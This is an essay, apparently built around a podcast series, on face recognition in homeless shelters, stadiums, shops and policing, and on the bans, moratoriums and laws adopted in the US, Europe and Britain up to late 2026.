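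Helen Knight, a guest on the episode, was in charge of technology at the Calgary Drop-In Centre in Canada when it tested face recognition in 2018. The centre already took clients' fingerprints. In Biometric Update's *Mall operator suspends use of facial recognition as Canadian privacy commissioners investigate*, Knight said that this distressed some clients, such as those who had been in prison or had paranoia. Frostbite had also damaged some clients' fingers, according to Biometric Update's *The last thing they have*. A camera avoids both problems. The 41 clients, volunteers and staff in the test all agreed to take part.

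Knight acknowledged that consent was hard to judge when a client was drunk, but she seems to have taken the problem seriously. Technology Magazine's *Calgary Drop-In Centre* (2019) describes a kiosk in the dining hall, built in the centre's own wood shop, with a video telling clients why the centre wanted their data. She told the magazine that "the client owns the key" because the data was anonymous unless the client was there. But the data stays anonymous only if nobody searches the system with another photo of the client, which police might well ask to do. As a non-profit, the centre also fell outside the main Canadian and Alberta privacy laws.

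Ray Bolling and Mary Sunden, two more guests, had worked on an older fingerprint system in Bergen County, New Jersey. Bolling's company, Eyemetric, helped build it, and Sunden ran it at the county's shelter. From 2010, people scanned a finger to get a meal or a bed. Bolling explained in CivSource's *New Jersey goes to biometrics for homeless services management* (2013) that the county wanted to count each person only once. In Security World Market's *New Jersey human services deploy effective biometrics*, Sunden credited the data on who used the shelter with winning grants and revealing a need for services for homeless women and young people.

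The county also promised not to check the prints against police databases. Governing's *Fingerprinting Helps Homeless Shelters Provide Faster Service* attributes the lack of complaints to that promise and to the shorter wait. That may be right, but the alternative to scanning a finger was going without dinner, so some people may have kept their objections to themselves. A shelter that let clients give a name or show a card instead would learn more about how many of them minded being scanned.

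### Tickets and banned lawyers

Stadium entry is the easiest of these uses to refuse, because anyone who would rather not use it can show a ticket at another gate. The episode on sport, "Your Face Could Be Your Ticket", came out during the pandemic, when touchless checks had an obvious appeal. Jeff Boehm of Wicket, a company that sells such systems, recalled in Stadium Tech Report's *Wicket COO Jeff Boehm discusses the power of facial authentication technology* that fans could get in without taking off their masks. The Cleveland Browns, the New York Mets and Atlanta's Mercedes-Benz Stadium have since used Wicket's software to check tickets. The industry prefers to call this "authentication", because the fans have enrolled and want to be recognized.

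That choice matters only while the other gate is open and the queue there is bearable. The ACLU of Florida adds that people cannot reset their faces the way they can reset a password, so a company with a record of a fan's face can recognize that fan permanently. A Los Angeles stadium executive has talked about accepting digital driving licences and eventually connecting all the stadium's systems.

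Venues can also use face recognition on people who have not enrolled. Madison Square Garden's owner put lawyers from firms that were suing it on an "attorney exclusion list" and used the technology to spot them at the door. Staff pulled one lawyer aside while she was accompanying her nine-year-old daughter's Girl Scout troop to a Christmas show, according to The Markup's *Face Scanning and the Freedom to Be Stupid in Public* (2023). The company called its policy straightforward and said the technology helped keep its venues safe. Hill told Apple News that using the technology to ban one's enemies was new, and she feared that other businesses would copy it. Casinos had done something similar for years. The National Academies found that they share lists of suspected cheats and card counters and use face recognition to look for them among arriving customers.

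The lawyers had bought tickets and walked through the same doors as everyone else. A venue can use the same camera over a door for both a voluntary ticket lane and a secret blacklist.

### Shoppers who never hear of it

In *Attention Shoppers*, Strong, Green and colleagues describe shop cameras that recognize customers, guess their age or mood, and show them how they would look in make-up. Shops mostly don't have to ask permission.

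Some of this software works without identifying anyone. To estimate age, it finds a face and runs it through a model trained on pictures of people of known ages. The result might be "woman, about 40". The software does not compare her face with a database, and the shop can delete the picture at once. Estimates of mood are less reliable, since people can smile when they are unhappy or frown when they are reading a label. For virtual make-up, the software locates the lips and eyes in a live picture and colours them in. Parham Aarabi's company, ModiFace, makes such a tool. L'Oréal, where Guive Balooch led the technology incubator, bought the company in 2018. Customers choose to try on lipstick with a phone, but shoppers have not chosen to be counted and followed around a shop by the software that Arun Nair's company, RetailNext, sells.

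A shop needs a database to identify a shopper. It compares each face with a watchlist of suspected shoplifters, or with pictures from earlier visits, and can then treat the shopper differently. Axios' *Facial recognition surges in retail stores* rightly cautions that a camera in a shop may do none of this, but customers can't tell by looking at it.

A company that guesses people's traits from their faces can also be closer to identifying them than it admits. Cadillac Fairview, a Canadian mall owner, hid cameras in its information kiosks to estimate shoppers' age and sex. It suspended their use in 2018 after the public found out, and said it kept no pictures. In October 2020, less than two months before Strong's episode, Canada's privacy commissioners reported that a contractor had stored about 5 million numerical representations of faces, the kind of data that software uses to recognize someone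 again. The company pointed to stickers on the mall doors that mentioned its privacy policy, but the commissioners did not accept that as consent.

Joseph Atick, a face recognition pioneer and the shopping episode's fourth guest, had worried about the industry for years. In 2014, he told The New York Times that companies should ask people before turning their faces into data. Many shops did not ask. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 without telling customers, and discouraged staff from mentioning it. The Federal Trade Commission found that the system had produced thousands of false matches and that staff had followed, searched or accused innocent people, including an 11-year-old girl. In December 2023, Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for five years. Supermarkets were still quietly adopting it two years later, judging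 by the headlines collected in Montclair State University's *Your every move is watched by facial recognition at some N.J. stores* (2025).

A sign on a shop door saying that facial recognition is in use gives people a real choice if there is another shop nearby, but a sign at one of the toll booths in Strong's reporting would do little for a driver with no other route.

People who know the rules may still not know which ones apply where they are standing. Strong noticed this when she crossed from public to private land in London. Near King's Cross station, a developer owns streets and squares that anyone may walk through. It ran face recognition on two cameras there from 2016 to 2018, and the police supplied pictures of people to look for. The public found out in 2019, more than a year after the developer stopped.

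## Who should set the rules, and what rules have followed?

"Who Owns Your Face?", the last of Strong's four episodes on police, came out eleven weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. Protests had spread across the United States, and police have a history of using face recognition to arrest protesters, according to the episode's description. Its guests included Toussaint Morrison, a musician and actor who organized Black Lives Matter protests. Organizers have more to fear from face recognition searches than most marchers because they appear in pictures of many protests.

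Another guest, Jameson Spivack of Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology, had described an earlier case that April in a podcast from Carnegie Council (2020), a New York ethics organization. During the 2015 protests over Freddie Gray's death, the company Geofeedia collected photos that people nearby had posted on social media. Baltimore County police ran the faces through Maryland's facial recognition system and arrested people with outstanding warrants for unrelated matters. The public found out only because the ACLU of Northern California obtained documents in which Geofeedia boasted about the work.

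Using face recognition at protests can do harm even when police identify people correctly, because somebody with an old warrant may stay home next time. The practice continued after Baltimore. In 2021, the Government Accountability Office found that six federal agencies had used face recognition on pictures of the unrest after George Floyd's death.

### Three companies step back

Within four days in June 2020, three large technology companies withdrew from at least part of the face recognition market. IBM said it would no longer sell general-purpose face recognition software, and its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, condemned the use of such software for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Amazon suspended police use of its product, Rekognition, for a year. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until there was a national law governing it.

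In Science Friday's *Protests Shine Light On Facial Recognition Tech Problems* (2020), Deborah Raji of New York University's AI Now Institute, also a guest on Strong's episode, welcomed the halts. She thought they would protect thousands of people, and that companies should not sell the technology while the policy debate continued. Raji had helped create the pressure for the halts. After *Gender Shades*, she and Joy Buolamwini tested more companies' software and found that Amazon's misclassified the sex of 31 percent of darker-skinned women but made no such errors with lighter-skinned men. Amazon was still selling the software even though it had seen its rivals criticized for the same fault.

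*Defund Facial Recognition*, a 2020 essay, suggests that the companies may have been thinking more about money and public relations than about Black lives. The halts were also narrower than they sounded. Microsoft had been trying to sell face recognition to the federal Drug Enforcement Administration since at least 2017, so it mattered whom the company counted as police. None of the three companies had supplied the software that picked out Robert Williams. It came from DataWorks Plus, a specialist company that promised no such halt.

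The promises have had a mixed history. Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in 2021. In 2024, the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. Amazon denied that this broke the moratorium, according to an article listed with Harvard Kennedy School's *A Discussion with Deborah Raji*. In 2023, IBM took a contract worth about £55 million for a British government system that includes face matching, and said the system was not for mass surveillance.

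### Is it up to the people?

Artem Kuharenko, the fourth guest, founded NTechLab, whose face recognition software runs on Moscow's cameras. He told Strong that people should decide what kind of world they want. That is a reasonable answer for an engineer, since nobody elected him and a company that imposed its own idea of a good society on a city would also deserve suspicion.

Moscow's residents had little say over the use of face recognition. In May 2019, the mayor announced plans for more than 200,000 cameras with the technology, and that September journalists reported that the authorities had ordered it for monitoring mass gatherings, according to Human Rights Watch (2019). One Muscovite, the activist Alena Popova, sued the city over the cameras, but a court dismissed her case.

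WIRED's *Inside Safe City, Moscow's AI Surveillance Dystopia* reports that police told a man named Vyborov he was under surveillance through Sfera, one of the city's face recognition systems, because he had taken part in unauthorized rallies. In 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the rights of Nikolay Glukhin, whom police had tracked down with face recognition after he carried a cardboard figure of a protester on the Moscow metro. By then Russia had left the court's system, so the ruling did little for anyone there. VSquare, an investigative outlet, found that Russia's presidential administration planned to spend more than 80 million roubles a year on an NTechLab licence.

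Strong and Kuharenko agree that builders should not set the rules, but they disagree about what a company may do until someone else sets them. Raji, who would have companies wait, has the clearest position of the three.

Some companies ask for rules, though Strong, talking to CyberWire, shared the Georgetown researchers' suspicion that these companies mainly want rules they can plan around. A company can operate under a strict rule if it knows the rule in advance, but it can't sell much under a ban.

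Washington State offers some support for this. In 2020 it passed a law on government use of face recognition, which Microsoft's Brad Smith welcomed with the words "Finally, progress". The bill's main sponsor worked for Microsoft. The AI Now Institute says that many organizations considered the law weak, that it undercut a possible ban, and that companies were calling for regulation while lobbying against bans and moratoriums. Still, the law generally requires police to get a warrant to identify people in real time or track them over time, and they must tell defendants before trial that they used the software.

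### The officers without names

In the summer of 2020, police leaders in Portland, Oregon, let officers tape over their names at protests. Christopher Howell, a self-taught programmer whom police had tear-gassed that June, decided to identify the officers with face recognition. Strong, Ryan-Mosley and colleagues (2020) interviewed him for *When the Camera Turns on Police*, and The New York Times' *Activists Turn Facial Recognition Tools Against the Police* (2020) explains how he did it.

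Howell found officers' names on city websites, then looked for pictures of them in news articles and on social media. Facebook was especially useful because officers had posted pictures of themselves at barbecues, sometimes in uniform. He used the thousands of images he gathered to build a recognition tool with TensorFlow, Google's free machine-learning software. "I'm not inventing anything new," he told the newspaper. The hard part was finding good pictures. By October the tool could recognize about 20 percent of the force, and he said it had helped a friend confirm one officer's identity.

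That September, Portland's council met to vote on banning face recognition by city agencies and by businesses in places open to the public. Howell asked at the meeting whether his project would become illegal. The mayor, Ted Wheeler, called the project "a little creepy", but a city lawyer said the bans did not apply to individuals. The council passed them unanimously. Howell had planned to release the tool, but he later worried that giving it to other people might break the new law, and took legal advice.

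Derek Carmon, a police spokesman, said that officers wore personnel numbers instead of names at protests to protect them from doxxing, the publication of private details that others can use to harass someone. Anyone with a complaint could quote the number. Portland later required officers at protests to wear a three-digit number on their helmets, according to Police Magazine.

A number is a fair compromise if people trust the department to act on complaints. Howell did not trust it, and the city had refused his request for a list matching officers' names to their numbers. But his tool could also harm officers who had done nothing wrong. If it covered only a fifth of the force, most officers whose pictures he entered would not be in it, and it could return a similar-looking colleague instead. The newsletter article *Face Recognition Face-Off* warns of harassment "and worse" for blameless officers.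 Unlike a detective, an angry stranger who gets an officer's name and Facebook page has no duty to check that the match is right.

Governments elsewhere reacted more harshly. Hong Kong police arrested Colin Cheung after he posted a video about a similar tool. In France, the artist Paolo Cirio put 4,000 police faces online to protest face recognition. The interior minister called this an "unbearable pillorying" of people who risk their lives, Biometric Update reported, and Cirio took the pictures down after the minister threatened legal action.

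Howell's case shows how many uses a ban on government or business use can leave uncovered. San Francisco's ban, the first in a large American city, covered only the government. Landlords there could still use the technology, according to Policing Project's *The growing world of face recognition legislation* (2019). Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton, gave Science Friday the example of the University of California, Los Angeles, which had considered scanning people on campus. A test by the campaign group Fight for the Future produced 58 false matches, largely of students of colour. A guard who believed one of those matches could call the police, who would then be acting on face recognition without using it themselves.

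Bans can also cover too much. San Francisco had to amend its ban within months so that city employees could unlock their work phones with their faces.

### What each kind of rule can do

Spivack and Garvie (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Legislative Approaches to Face Recognition in the United States*, divide moratoriums into those that run for a fixed time and those that last until the legislature acts, for instance by expressly authorizing the technology. The difference matters most when lawmakers do nothing, which is common, because police can then resume using face recognition when a fixed moratorium ends but not under the other kind.

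| Rule | Harm it mainly addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on police use | Surveillance of protesters, and arrests after false matches | Private use, and favours from police elsewhere |
| Moratorium | The same harms, while it lasts | What happens afterwards |
| Warrant for live use or tracking | Police following people without a judge's knowledge | False matches, since a judge may approve a search with a poor picture |
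| Limit to serious crimes | Searches and arrests over petty offences | Mistakes in serious cases |
| Duty to tell defendants | Trials in which the defence cannot question the match | The arrest itself, and people whom police never charge |
| Duty to publish figures | Secrecy about how often police search | Any use that police are willing to report |

Willie Allen Lynch's case shows why it matters to tell defendants about facial recognition searches. Police in Jacksonville, Florida, arrested him in 2015 for selling $50 worth of crack cocaine. A search had returned Lynch and four other people, and according to Spivack and Garvie, it was the only thing tying him to the sale. His lawyer received no information about the other four. Lynch, who says he is innocent, was sentenced to eight years in prison. A rule requiring yearly totals to be published would not have helped him, and Spivack told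 Carnegie Council that such rules are very weak.

The choice between these rules depends largely on what one thinks is wrong with face recognition. If the problem is false matches, better software, better pictures and stricter detective work might be enough. Spivack thinks accuracy is only half the problem. The better the software gets, he said, "the more perfect of a surveillance tool it becomes", because it lets a government identify crowds secretly and from a distance. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) gives the EFF's similar view that the technology is too dangerous whether or not it is accurate.

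Under a ban, though, the Indiana police who found a gunman through Clearview in 20 minutes would have had to find him another way, or might not have found him at all. The Perpetual Line-Up's *A Risk Framework for Law Enforcement Face Recognition*, also from Georgetown, argues that rules should distinguish between uses, because some resemble long-standing police practice and others threaten established rights. On that reasoning, searching for one suspect after a shooting and scanning everyone at a march should fall under different rules. That distinction is difficult to apply because the same database and software can do both, and Baltimore County's police searched one face at a time.

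### American rules since 2020

The United States still has no federal law specifically on face recognition. Democrats introduced a bill to halt federal use in the same week of June 2020 that Boston voted for its ban, Democracy Now! reported. *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) describes the Democrats' version of 25 September 2026, which would stop federal agencies from acquiring such systems and withhold some grants from states that did not pass matching bans. Most earlier bills failed, many without leaving committee, according to Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Policy Landscape, Terms, and Definitions*.

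Cities acted first. By July 2020, ten had banned government use of facial recognition, all of them in California and Massachusetts. Portland followed in September and Minneapolis in February 2021. Ban the Scan's campaign page, *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, still listed both cities in November 2026, along with Boston and San Francisco, while New York's proposals were waiting for a vote.

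Other places passed restrictions and then loosened them or let them lapse.

| Place | First restriction | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| California | No face recognition on police body cameras, from 2020 | The moratorium expired on 1 January 2023 |
| Vermont | Ban on police use, 2020 | Exception for sexual exploitation of children, 2021 |
| Virginia | Local police needed the legislature's approval, from July 2021 | Police could use approved software for listed purposes, from July 2022 |
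| New Orleans | Ban on police use, December 2020 | Exception for violent crimes, July 2022 |

Some states have "backtracked" on broad bans, as MultiState's *Lessons from Regulating Facial Recognition Technology* says, but by the end of 2024, fifteen states limited police use of facial recognition in some way. Maryland, whose system Spivack had called one of the most invasive in the country, passed a law that year that restricts searches to listed crimes, requires police to tell defendants about them, and forbids searches with an artist's sketch.

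Police have found ways around some of the bans that remain. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. A year later it found that police in New Orleans had received live alerts from a private camera network, although the city's rules allowed only searches for particular suspects. Officers made arrests after the alerts, though they did not operate the cameras themselves. To work, a ban has to cover the results police accept from others as well as the software they own.

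A city also cannot bind the federal government. Immigration agents now carry an app, Mobile Fortify, that can identify someone from a phone picture. In February 2026, federal agents approached activists who were following their vehicles in Minneapolis, where the council had banned face recognition after Floyd's murder. Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, discussed the government's wider AI surveillance there with two campaigners.

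### Europe limits live use, and Britain expands it

The European Union's AI Act, whose prohibitions took effect in February 2025, forbids police to use live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes. They may look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, try to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or search for suspects in listed serious crimes. Each country must first pass its own law allowing these uses. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand, though in an emergency police can start without approval and request it within 24 hours. The Act also bans building face databases by untargeted scraping, which is how Clearview built its own.

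The rules for searching recorded footage are looser than those for scanning faces live. Police who are barred from scanning a march as it passes can film it and search the footage that evening, and a protester may not see much difference. France has extended its limits on face recognition in public cameras to the end of 2030, but investigators can still compare a face from the footage with a national police database, according to *Facial Recognition CCTV Ban* (2026) by CaraComp, which sells face recognition software. In 2025, Hungary passed a law that let police use face recognition to identify people at banned Pride marches.

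Britain, which is outside the EU, has no specific law on police use of face recognition. On 11 August 2020, the day before Strong's first episodes came out, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. The police wrote clearer policies and kept using the technology. By 2026 London had fixed face recognition cameras as well as vans, and the High Court had accepted the Metropolitan Police's current rules.

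On 4 November 2026, the UK government promised a law on police use of facial recognition. Under the plans in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police could use live facial recognition only when they believed that wanted people might be in the area. A new watchdog would check police forces and could ask a court to stop any force that broke the rules. Shops would get a separate legal code. Civil liberties groups had called the technology "intrusive" and "indiscriminate", according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. The test for live use will do little to reassure them, since police could say that a wanted person might be on almost any busy street in London.

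The Home Office can point to fixed cameras in Croydon, which led to 173 arrests in about six months. Crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent compared with the year before, though that comparison can't show how much of the fall was due to the cameras. At the Notting Hill Carnival, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaking their conditions. The other 79 were also correct matches, so making the software more accurate wouldn't settle how often police should stop people like them.

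The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says only that the government "intends to introduce" the law. The government had already put £11 million into tripling the number of live face recognition vans in England and Wales.
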